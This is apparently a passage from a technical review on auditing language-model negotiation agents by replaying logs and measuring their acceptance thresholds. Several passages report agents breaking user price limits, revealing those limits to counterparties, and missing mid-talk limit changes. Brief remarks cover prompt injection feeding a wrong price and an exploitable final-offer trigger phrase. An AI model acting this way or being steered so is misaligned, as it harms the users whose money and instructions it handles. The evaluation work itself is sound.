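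Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for asking the delegate in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had other models predict how 18 models would decide a new case, with and without the model's explanation of a similar decision. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 said it had let a car continue straight because it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

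Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, which the researchers took as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such sign in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The two studies used different tests, so the question of self-knowledge remains open. It matters less for a logged negotiation because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt.

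### Stated prices and actual choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. The two often differ in people, and they also differ in language models. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them concrete cases. GPT-4.1's rate of following a principle differed between the two settings by an average of 37 percentage points.

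The size of this gap depends partly on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences matched choices much better when models could decline to state a preference. When models could also decline to choose in concrete cases, many did so consistently, and the match disappeared. If a delegate's threshold changes from round to round, "it depends" may be the most accurate answer to a general question about what it would pay.

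A delegate's stated reservation price may also depend on how the investigator asks for it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and the other asked how far the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost the same, the second question should give a difference of $50. The answers disagreed by large amounts, and no single set of values could reproduce them. A delegate has to make the same kind of judgement when its user doesn't give a limit.

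Getting the same answer every time doesn't solve this. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the smallest share of $100 it would accept in the ultimatum game, and it answered $1 in all 100 runs. But across four models and five kinds of decision, replacing open questions with lists of options significantly changed the answers in 55% of comparisons.

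Past behaviour may be a better guide. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard preference tests with play in three games that set individual against shared interests. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. None of the games involved haggling, but the result is a reason to replay a delegate's decisions rather than give it a questionnaire.

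### Checking a stated threshold

Testing a stated price takes far fewer replays than searching for the threshold. Suppose the delegate says its round 3 threshold is $88. If that is right, it should accept $88 in about half of replays. The earlier curve predicts about 2 acceptances in 20 replays, and a delegate with a true threshold of $88 would accept 2 or fewer times in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20.

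If the investigator treats 6 to 14 acceptances out of 20 as agreement, this test catches an answer that is $5 too high about 93% of the time. An answer of $82 would usually pass, because 20 replays can't detect an error of $1.

The investigator must keep the question out of the transcript they replay. Gu and colleagues warn that a model tends to stay consistent with what it said earlier in a conversation, so a delegate that has just named $88 might accept $88 for that reason alone. The investigator should also ask in several separate runs, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that explanations, like decisions, can vary from run to run.

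A mismatch shows that the delegate's answer doesn't describe its behaviour in round 3, but not that the delegate was trying to deceive anyone. It may have answered a different question. For example, a delegate that says $100 may be reporting its instructed limit. If it accepts $99 in a replay of round 5, its answer was about right as a limit but wrong for round 3.

A correct price doesn't confirm the delegate's reasons, either. If the delegate says it refused $90 because the seller was coming down quickly, the investigator has to edit the seller's earlier prices and see whether the refusal goes away. Asking is probably most useful for finding edits to try, since the delegate may suggest one the investigator hadn't thought of. The suggestion still needs testing, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give open-ended explanations, the models often made confident, specific claims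 that were wrong.

### Putting the price in code

The other proposal is to write the threshold down, so that nobody has to infer it. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a system for freight brokers, who bargain with trucking companies (carriers) over the price of moving a load. A pricing model supplies a floor, a target and a maximum price. The broker's offers follow Faratin's formula, but they rise from the floor to the target instead of to a reservation price. The number that shapes the curve, written e earlier and β here, is set to 3/s, where s is the gap between target and floor as a percentage of the floor. If the gap is 1%, the broker has little to gain by holding out, and it concedes 79% of the gap by the halfway point. If the gap is 10%, it concedes only 10% of it by then.

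The pricing model can change the target during the talks, which can make the formula retract an offer. Suppose the floor is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The broker offers $2,030 in round 5. Fuel prices then jump and the target rises to $2,300, so the broker should be willing to pay more. But the gap is now 15%, so β falls from 1 to 0.2 and the formula gives $2,023 for round 6, which is $7 less than the broker's last offer.

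To prevent this, the code finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer, rounds up to the next whole round and continues from there. In the example, $2,030 falls at round 6.31 of the new curve, so the broker moves to round 7 of that curve and offers $2,050. If the target drops below the last offer, the broker repeats that offer. Since the curve never falls, the broker's offers can't fall, however often the target changes.

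The broker accepts a carrier's price if it is no higher than the broker's own offer for that round. Anyone who can see the code and its inputs can tell that the acceptance threshold in round 6 is $2,050 without running any replays.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this rule with GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model that chose its own prices. Both faced the same five types of simulated carrier.

| | Coded rule | Language model |
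|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| The same, with carriers that barely moved from their opening price | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| The same, with carriers that opened very high and made one large cut | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Savings on completed deals, as a share of the price range | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Retracted offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in the overall deal rate was not statistically significant. The coded rule saved more per deal, but that average leaves out failed negotiations. If a failure counts as zero savings, the two brokers' average savings are almost equal, at 0.444 and 0.447.

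The language model's retractions are a weakness. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also describes a model buyer that weakened its position by lowering its own earlier offers. However, the prompt in the freight test deliberately left out any rule against retracting, so a stricter prompt might have prevented many of the retractions.

The main objection to coded rules is that they give up the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, and the results with stubborn carriers support it. The formula responds only to the round number and the price target, and a carrier's refusal to move changes neither. A developer can code some flexibility. In a larger test, a rule that mirrored the carrier's concessions and occasionally made an extra one closed 26.1% of deals with the most stubborn carriers, while the freight formula closed 4.6%. But with carriers that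 opened very high, it closed only 6.5%, compared with the formula's 25.2%. A developer also can't anticipate every offer. If the bicycle seller offers to include a lock and lights for $82, a rule with a threshold of $78 refuses, whereas a language model could consider what the extras are worth.

### A negotiation policy with a version history

A developer can keep adding rules as new situations arise. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, a coding agent does this. It reviews finished games, edits the negotiating agent's code and checks the new version against replays, held-out records or limited live play. After 725 saved revisions, the negotiating agent ranked first in its competition.

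One early rule made the agent accept certain shares of the pot if the opponent's message contained phrases announcing a final offer. An opponent who discovered this could have exploited it just by using one of those phrases. A later revision deleted the rule. Replays might have missed it because they never included such a phrase, but anyone reading the code could see it.

The code can be hard to read, though. The final version makes about 38 strategy checks per bargaining move, and their order matters. The conditions for one rule that rejects low offers held 451 times in the recorded games. Other rules took priority in 69 of those cases, and the agent accepted the offer in 12 of those 69. Someone who read only the rejection rule would have predicted no acceptances.

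Coded rules can also be less orderly than a single threshold. One revision's tests pass only if the agent accepts a repeated offer of 45.2% of the pot but refuses one of 48%. This is because the developers' coding agent had written an exception for a narrow case, which a bisection search could easily miss.

### The model that reads the messages

A pricing rule written in code needs a number as input, so a language model first has to turn the seller's message into a price. Suppose the rule has a threshold of $78 and the bicycle seller writes in round 3, "I could do 75 if you collect it tonight, otherwise 90." The code accepts if the model outputs $75 and refuses if it outputs $90.

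Prompt injection is the use of instructions in a message to take over a model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their design guards against it because the pricing code never processes the carrier's text. This protects the formula, but a misleading message could still cause the model to pass it the wrong price. Even code without a language model can misread text. One revision in the self-evolving system fixed a misreading by giving a current recommendation more weight than earlier wording about skipping.

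Neither system provides much evidence about how often such errors happen. The freight broker used message templates instead of a language model, and the simulated carriers that ran on language models had instructions to state their prices in a set format. The self-evolving system's final analysis covered games with its language-model judge and message writer switched off.

An investigator can replay the reading step on its own by giving the model the seller's message many times and counting how often it outputs each price. If it outputs $75 in 14 of 20 replays and $90 in the other 6, a delegate that accepts $75 and rejects $90 will accept about 70% of the time, even though its pricing rule is not random.

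## Whether language-model delegates have a stable acceptance threshold

A replay can recover an acceptance threshold only if the delegate has one, as a delegate with a coded price limit does. A language model accepts each offer with some probability, which need not fall steadily as the price rises. Even if it does, the threshold may be a number the model picked up in training, unrelated to what the user would gain or lose by refusing. The threshold may also shift when the seller words the same offer differently.

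### Acceptance as the price changes

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured thresholds much like the one in round 3 of the bicycle log. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), they had six models decide for a user whether to accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They tried 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000, repeated each question five times and fitted a logistic curve to find the threshold.

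In most cases, acceptance switched sharply from "no" to "yes" as the sum rose, which indicates a threshold. The threshold varied widely between models. For the extra hour, it was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

There were also exceptions that would mislead a bisection search. Every model tended, in at least one scenario, to refuse or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer looked suspicious, much as a delegate buying a bicycle might distrust a price of $5. Some models also tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, although they accepted sums close to these.

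*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports similarly sharp switches when models chose between money now and more money later. A $1 change in the later sum could reverse the choice, which the paper takes as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference. That seems too strong, since a coded rule with a coherent limit also switches within a dollar. Better evidence of incoherence is that the switches came far from the theoretical points of indifference, and that models sometimes took the money now when the later sum was 20 times as large.

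A threshold at the edge of the range is harder to interpret. Corazzini and colleagues found one when Google's Gemma-7B played the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 points. The model accepted almost any positive offer, so its threshold was close to 1, the smallest possible offer. When the prompts gave the players a gender, the threshold was about 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female responders.

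A model that accepts every offer may prefer any gain to none, or it may say yes to whatever it sees. Corazzini and colleagues assumed it had a preference and used a formula in which a player who gets x while the other gets more, y, values the deal at x − α(y − x), where α measures dislike of being behind. They estimated α at 0.454, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for people. But a player with that α would value one point out of ten at 1 − 0.454 × 8 ≈ −2.6 and refuse it. The model accepted such offers, so the estimate doesn't fit its behaviour with large pots. Testing whether the model had a preference at all would require changing the payoff for refusing.

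### Paying the model to refuse

Bin Tareaf made this change for twelve models. The ultimatum game resembles a replay of the last round because the responder's decision ends the talks. The responder received offers from a fixed schedule: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 or 50 points out of 100. Refusing left it with nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered one. A responder that only maximizes points should accept every offer in the ordinary version and refuse anything below 40 in the altered one.

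The offers of 33 and 37 are the most revealing because human responders often refuse offers below about a third of the pot, and a model can learn this from published experiments. A model that copied this pattern would refuse low offers in both versions but accept 33 and 37, even when refusing paid more. When the models made the offers themselves, seven of the nine never received an offer between 30 and 40.

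| Threshold when refusing began to pay 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoff required | R1-Distill |
| Moved up, but not to the right place | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | three models |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Could not be located | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

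In the altered version of the game, where a refusal earned 40 points, R1-Distill refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen2.5-7B also ended up with a threshold within one step of the one that maximizes the payoff. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. Its threshold was therefore close to the human one rather than the payoff-maximizing one, and it had no threshold in the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points in the altered one.

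An average acceptance rate does not show whether a delegate has a threshold. In the invented round 3 grid, the delegate had a threshold of $81 and accepted 70 of 140 offers. A delegate with no threshold that tossed a coin at every price would also accept about 70.

Scoring each decision by whether it paid is a weak test of whether a model follows the payoffs. In Bin Tareaf's altered version, a model that refused everything would be right about all six offers below 40 and score at least 67%, above the twelve models' median of 61%. Two models, Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2, did refuse nearly everything in the ordinary version, where accepting always pays. Such a model would seem to follow the payoffs if judged by its average in the altered version, but its acceptance rates at each offer in both versions show that it does not.

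Bin Tareaf concludes that a threshold is evidence of something like a preference only if it moves with the incentive. A threshold that stays at the same number may be a memorised figure, which is little help in predicting what the model would do if the user had a better alternative. A real preference could also stay fixed, since a responder that insists on an equal split would refuse everything below 50 in both versions. But such a preference doesn't explain the two models whose thresholds fell, because a better payoff for refusing should never make a responder willing to accept less.

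These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and only R1-Distill was trained to reason before answering. One such model isn't enough to show that reasoning training was the cause, and the study doesn't show how larger models behave.

Some evidence suggests that larger models do better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts, with the payoff formulas in the prompt. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. The models also responded to incentives. Among the factors the experiment varied, the patience that the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in how the models split the gains. By contrast, the small models in Shah and colleagues' study mostly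 ignored time pressure.

Never accepting a loss shows only that the threshold is on the right side of the reservation price, not how close it is.

A walk-away rule in the prompt may not give a language model a stable acceptance threshold. In freight tests by Nguyen and colleagues, simulated carriers run by language models had the same walk-away rules as coded carriers, but the more stubborn types reached agreement much more often than their coded versions, in one comparison 63.0% of the time against 4.4%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models occasionally ignored the rules.

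### Goods with several attributes

When the bicycle seller includes a lock and lights, a single price threshold describes the delegate's decision only if the delegate values the extras at the same amount of money each time.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, tested for such consistency in hotel bookings. The benchmark has 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, which Kireyev gave to 28 models twice, with the order of the hotels swapped the second time. For choices between two hotels, the probability of booking A is

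P(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + γ·(x_A − x_B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, f gives the effect of price, x lists the other attributes, and γ gives their weights. The constant c measures any tendency to book whichever hotel appears first.

Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so Kireyev could not estimate any preferences for them. A negotiating delegate might similarly favor "accept" if its prompt always lists it before "counter-offer". Swapping the two is an easy way to check.

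Of the other 23 models, 21 were clearly less likely to book a hotel as its price rose. For some, the likelihood fell steadily, while for two small models it barely changed up to about $200 and then fell. GPT-5.4 Nano was less likely to book the very cheapest rooms than slightly more expensive ones, perhaps because it associated low prices with poor quality.

With f(p) = β ln p, the value of one extra point of review score, for a room at $250, is

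(γ_review / |β|) × $250.

Dividing one weight by the other separates what a model prefers from how consistently it chooses. If two models have the same preferences, the more consistent one has proportionally larger weights, so the ratio is the same. In the replay curve, the threshold θ similarly describes preference, and the spread s describes consistency. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they leaned towards price or quality.

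Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of a review point ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Within one family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. On the same set of choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. An auditor therefore can't assume that a delegate's threshold will stay the same when the developer replaces the model, even with a smaller version of the same one.

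The dollar amounts also depended on the question's format. When Kireyev prompted models to reason before answering, the value of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. When the prompt added a short description of the client, the value rose from $70 to $215 for Gemma2 9B. The ranking of the models was more stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between the original format and every variant. This favors replaying the delegate's own prompt over testing the same model on separate questions, which could give a quite different dollar figure.

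Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used a similar method with 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. They left out several small models, some of which always chose the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices. The table gives results for the three larger models. The fit is 0 if the attributes explain none of the choices and 1 if they explain all of them.

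| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, averaged over both orders | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Extra for a harbour view, original order | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 |
| The same, with the rooms swapped | HK$193 | HK$365 | HK$241 |
| Extra for club access, original order | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| The same, with the rooms swapped | HK$1,529 | HK$1,473 | HK$725 |

Llama and GPT-4o fit the formula reasonably well, but the estimated value they placed on the view changed about threefold when the researchers swapped the rooms' positions. Gemini's estimates barely changed, and they also varied least when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. A good fit to one set of choices therefore doesn't guarantee a stable value, so the auditor has to repeat the measurement.

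The models valued an amenity more when its description was longer. Cutting a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved what they would pay for club access. Adding two sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Some of this is reasonable, because a club with free breakfast is worth more than one whose benefits aren't described. But the results also suggest that a bicycle seller could raise a delegate's threshold just by writing more about the lock.

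These estimates rely on the assumption that a model ranks all its options on one scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports this. For seven recent models, a single ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices on subjects such as countries and policies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found evidence against the assumption in every model and dataset tested.

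The latter paper relies on a property that any single scale with random noise must have. Suppose a delegate prefers the bare bicycle at $78 to the bicycle with a lock at $82 in 70% of replays, and prefers the bicycle with a lock to the bicycle with a lock and lights at $86 in 80%. It should then prefer the bare bicycle to the one with a lock and lights at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often, and by more, than noise could explain. Ford and colleagues note that people rank options inconsistently mostly when the options are nearly equal in value, and that serious inconsistencies are rare once noise is taken into account.

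The two results are compatible because one ranking can predict most choices while the rest follow a different pattern. Near its threshold, a delegate is choosing between options it values almost equally, so an auditor should be most careful about assuming a single scale there.

### Wording, language and the course of the talks

Many of the thresholds in Cedro and colleagues' study changed with the wording. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's threshold for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from €11.09 to €6.74, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama 3.3 70B's threshold was €0.96 whether the appointment was with a lawyer, a doctor or a hairdresser, but it exceeded €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. Because the models' thresholds moved in different directions, an auditor can't apply a standard correction.

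Only some changes in presentation matter. Across several games, Bin Tareaf found that giving the models the same information in another form had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content of the prompt had a significant effect in 56 of 111. A few changes of form had very large effects, however. Swapping the order of the two possible actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The emotional tone of a prompt can also matter. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game when the researchers induced sadness or disgust.

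The results of changing the language of the talks are harder to interpret, because the change can affect both sides. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games that four older OpenAI and Anthropic models played in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati.

| Ultimatum game | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
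| Average opening offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |

The drops in acceptance for Punjabi and Gujarati were statistically significant, and the same pattern appeared with three other versions of the prompt, including one in the language's own script. But offers were also lower in Punjabi, which may explain that drop without any change in the responder's threshold. In Gujarati the average offer was almost the same as in English, so a change in the threshold is more plausible there. But the Gujarati offers varied more, and a larger number of very low ones could explain some of the refusals. Presenting the same schedule of offers in every language would show whether the threshold changes.

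In a second game, the models haggled over the price of an item. At least 97% of negotiations ended in a deal in every language, and the language had no significant effect on how the buyer and seller split the gains. The bicycle negotiation is more like this game than the ultimatum game, so a delegate's threshold in the bicycle negotiation might be less sensitive to language than the ultimatum results suggest.

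Earlier moves in a negotiation can affect the outcome more than the delegate's own priorities do. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* describes agents that bargained over ten terms of a car deal, such as price, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. Some also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

The agents understood these lists. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct. But the agents didn't use this knowledge to get better deals. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, giving the list only to the seller lowered the seller's average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers gave buyers the car model or interior they wanted without getting a higher price in return.

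The researchers then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. When both agents were informed, this raised the failure rate of talks from 13% to 20% and didn't make the deals more efficient. So even if a delegate's reasoning describes the seller's priorities accurately, an auditor can't conclude that the delegate based its concessions on those priorities.

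The final price of the car followed the first price either side proposed much more closely than it followed the weight either side put on price. If the bicycle delegate behaves the same way, its round 3 threshold of $81 partly reflects the seller's opening price of $110. The investigator can test this by changing the opening price to $130 and measuring the threshold again.

A higher threshold in round 3 could mean that the delegate is simply anchoring on the opening price, or that it expects a seller who starts at $130 to keep prices higher in later rounds. Replaying the last round rules out the second explanation because no later offers follow. If the opening price still shifts the threshold, the delegate is either anchoring on it or treating a high price as a sign of a better bicycle. Stating the bicycle's condition and market value in the log would help separate these two explanations.

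*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), now mainly of historical interest, reports 41 negotiations in which visitors to a public event tried to buy a used car from ChatGPT 3.5. Final prices varied widely, and the model sometimes raised its price for no reason. The spread in final prices isn't evidence of an unstable threshold, because the prompt gave the model no minimum price and each visitor had a different conversation. Only replays from the same point could have shown whether the model had a stable threshold.

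### What an auditor should test before relying on a threshold

The simplest test is to check whether the acceptance rate falls steadily as the price rises. For the bicycle delegate, the auditor could run 20 replays each at $5, $40, $70, $80, $90 and $110, with a few extra at $79 and $81 in case the delegate treats $80 as special. If the acceptance rate is about the same at every price, there is no threshold to estimate. If it rises and falls more than chance would explain, the auditor should report the rate at each price and avoid bisection.

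If there is a threshold, the auditor should check whether it moves with the outside option. One way is to add a confirmed offer of an identical bicycle elsewhere for $75 and replay the fifth round. A delegate that accepted $99 in that round should now refuse anything much above $75. If both thresholds are estimated as precisely as the earlier one for round 3, each has a standard error of about $0.67, and their difference has a standard error of about $0.95. A shift of less than about $1.90 could then be chance, but a fall of more than $20 would be obvious. If the threshold doesn't move, it may still predict what the delegate does in this negotiation, but the auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence of a reservation price.

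The remaining test is to measure the threshold again with the seller's message reworded in several ways, without changing its content, and with the delegate's possible actions in a different order. If the delegate will also negotiate in other languages, each language needs its own measurement. If, for example, the rewordings give thresholds from $74 to $88, the earlier interval of $79.70 to $82.30 is correct only for the original message, and the auditor should report the wider range.

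## What changing the user's instructions shows

An investigator can raise the most the user lets the bicycle delegate pay from $100 to $110, then measure its round 3 threshold again. If the threshold rises from about $81 to about $91, the user controls the price at which the delegate accepts. If it stays at about $81, it comes from something else, perhaps the model's idea of a fair price for a used bicycle.

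### The slope test

The investigator makes two copies of the log, changes the limit to $90 in one and $110 in the other, and replays round 3 over a grid of prices in each. The slope is

(threshold with a $110 limit − threshold with a $90 limit) / $20,

or the number of dollars the threshold moves for each dollar of change in the limit. A slope near 1 means that the limit drives acceptance, and a slope near 0 means that something else does. The original threshold, measured at $100, shows whether the relationship is roughly a straight line.

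Suppose the three thresholds are $77, $81 and $86, which gives a slope of 0.45. With 140 replays for each limit, as in the earlier grid, the slope's standard error is about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.54 and excludes both 0 and 1. The grid has to be wider than the earlier one because a slope of 1 would put one threshold at about $91, above the earlier grid's highest price.

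A delegate's slope can be low in one round and high in another, as with the coded delegate that has a rising threshold and a fixed target of $60.

| Round | Threshold, $90 limit | Threshold, $100 limit | Threshold, $110 limit | Slope | Slope if the target is 60% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64.50 | $66 | $67.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 2 | $69 | $72 | $75 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 3 | $73.50 | $78 | $82.50 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
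| 4 | $78 | $84 | $90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 5 | $90 | $100 | $110 | 1 | 1 |

The last column describes a delegate that sets its own target at 60% of whatever limit it has. With a $100 limit, its thresholds match the first delegate's in every round, so replays of the original log can't distinguish them. Replaying round 1 with a different limit can show which of the two rules a delegate follows.

### What a slope near zero means

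A delegate can follow its user's limit and still have a low slope before the last round. A patient buyer's threshold, given by the earlier formula (1 − δ)v + δm, depends mostly on the price it expects next. Suppose a delegate treats its limit as v, expects to buy at $80 in the next round and has a δ of 0.95. Its thresholds for the three limits are $80.50, $81 and $81.50, a slope of 0.05. A higher limit gives it little reason to pay more now because it expects a price of $80 soon.

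Another delegate might refuse anything above $81 because it thinks the bicycle is worth no more than that. Its slope is 0, but 140 replays per limit are too few to distinguish that from 0.05. The two delegates behave differently in round 5 because no later price is coming. The first then accepts any price up to its limit, which gives a slope of 1, while the second still refuses $85 and has a slope of 0.

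The investigator should also try a limit below the measured threshold. A delegate that accepts prices up to $81 or its limit, whichever is lower, has the same threshold with limits of $90, $100 and $110, but its threshold falls to $70 when the limit is $70. If a delegate with a $70 limit still accepts $78, it is disobeying its user, which matters more than the slope.

Very large edits can produce odd behaviour. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), an early study, raised the amount a GPT-4 buyer was willing to pay to about ten times the seller's production cost. The buyer became four times as likely to answer the seller's first price with a higher one. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 treated meeting the seller in the middle as a requirement, even when the middle was above the asking price. A bicycle delegate with a $1,000 limit might do something similar, so a slope measured between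 $100 and $1,000 would be a poor guide to how it behaves near $100.

### Replacing a limit or announcing a new one

The investigator can overwrite the $100 in the original instruction, or leave it there and add a message from the user before round 3 that lowers the limit to $90. Overwriting shows what the delegate would have done with a different limit from the start. Adding the message also tests whether the delegate notices the change.

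Delegates sometimes miss a change to the user's limit during a negotiation. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on simulated consumer negotiations, such as refunds and deposits. In 30% of the situations, the simulated user tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 15% were worse than the current limit, including 13% that met only the old one. If a bicycle delegate did this, an investigator who changed the limit by adding a message would measure a low slope, even though the delegate might have followed a $90 limit given at the start.

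If the replay starts in round 3, overwriting the limit leaves a transcript that still reflects the old one. The investigator should change any note in which the delegate mentioned $100. The earlier offers are harder to deal with, because a delegate that opens at 60% of its limit would have offered $54 instead of $60 if its limit had been $90. Keeping the $60 offer measures the effect of the limit with the earlier talks held fixed, which may be smaller than the effect of a $90 limit from round 1.

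### Why final prices are a poor substitute

Most published experiments report the final price instead of the threshold, and the two can respond very differently to an edited limit.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and homes. In the prompt, they gave the buyer a budget and told it to get the lowest possible price and reject anything above the budget. They tried five budgets for each product, from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Since the highest and lowest budgets differed by more than 40% of the retail price, each extra dollar of budget raised the final price by less than 23 cents on average.

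The thresholds may have moved much more. Buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept as soon as the seller's price fell below the budget, which suggests a threshold close to the budget and a slope near 1. A larger budget then has little effect on the final price because sellers rarely ask for more than retail. The exceptions came mostly after a seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, and some of those buyers paid more than retail.

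The final price can also follow the limit exactly because the agent revealed it. The models in Liu's benchmark told the other side their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. The scripted counterparty then offered exactly that limit and refused to move. A simple rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the available gain, and adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced this to zero. When an agent reveals its limit to such a counterparty, a user who raises the limit by $10 pays $10 more, even if the agent's rule for accepting offers hasn't changed. Real counterparties are usually less ruthless, but an investigator who finds that prices follow the limit should check whether the agent revealed it in its messages.

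A constant final price is ambiguous too. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, two small OpenAI models settled near $225,000 whichever side they played, and the researchers suggest they were aiming at a fixed target. But $225,000 was also the seller's limit, so a weak seller pushed down to its limit would have produced the same result. Changing the seller's limit to $215,000 would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

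### Instructions about style

The best-known evidence that instructions hardly matter comes from Project Deal, an employee marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025. In two of its four parallel markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead, so differences between the models' results there are unlikely to reflect differences between their users.

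The broken folding bike that sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku was an extreme case. Among items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid an average of $2.45 less. Those are large effects in a market where the median price was $12.

Participants had also told their agents how to bargain. Some wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, while one asked the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for that, the effect of aggressiveness shrank to $0.95 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was also not significant (p = 0.778).

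These results are weaker evidence against an effect of instructions than they first appear. Participants chose their own style, so the results compare different people with different goods. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

The asking price was also an instruction. Sellers who named higher prices got more money, which fits the idea that numbers in the instructions affect the outcome even if tone doesn't. This isn't proof, because sellers with better goods also ask for more.

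The agents did follow instructions about style. When a participant asked for the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the agent used it throughout the talks. An instruction can therefore change nearly every message an agent writes without changing the prices it accepts. Comparing the agent's price thresholds with and without the instruction shows whether those prices changed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and their agents then haggled over the books. The company re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Here too, the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

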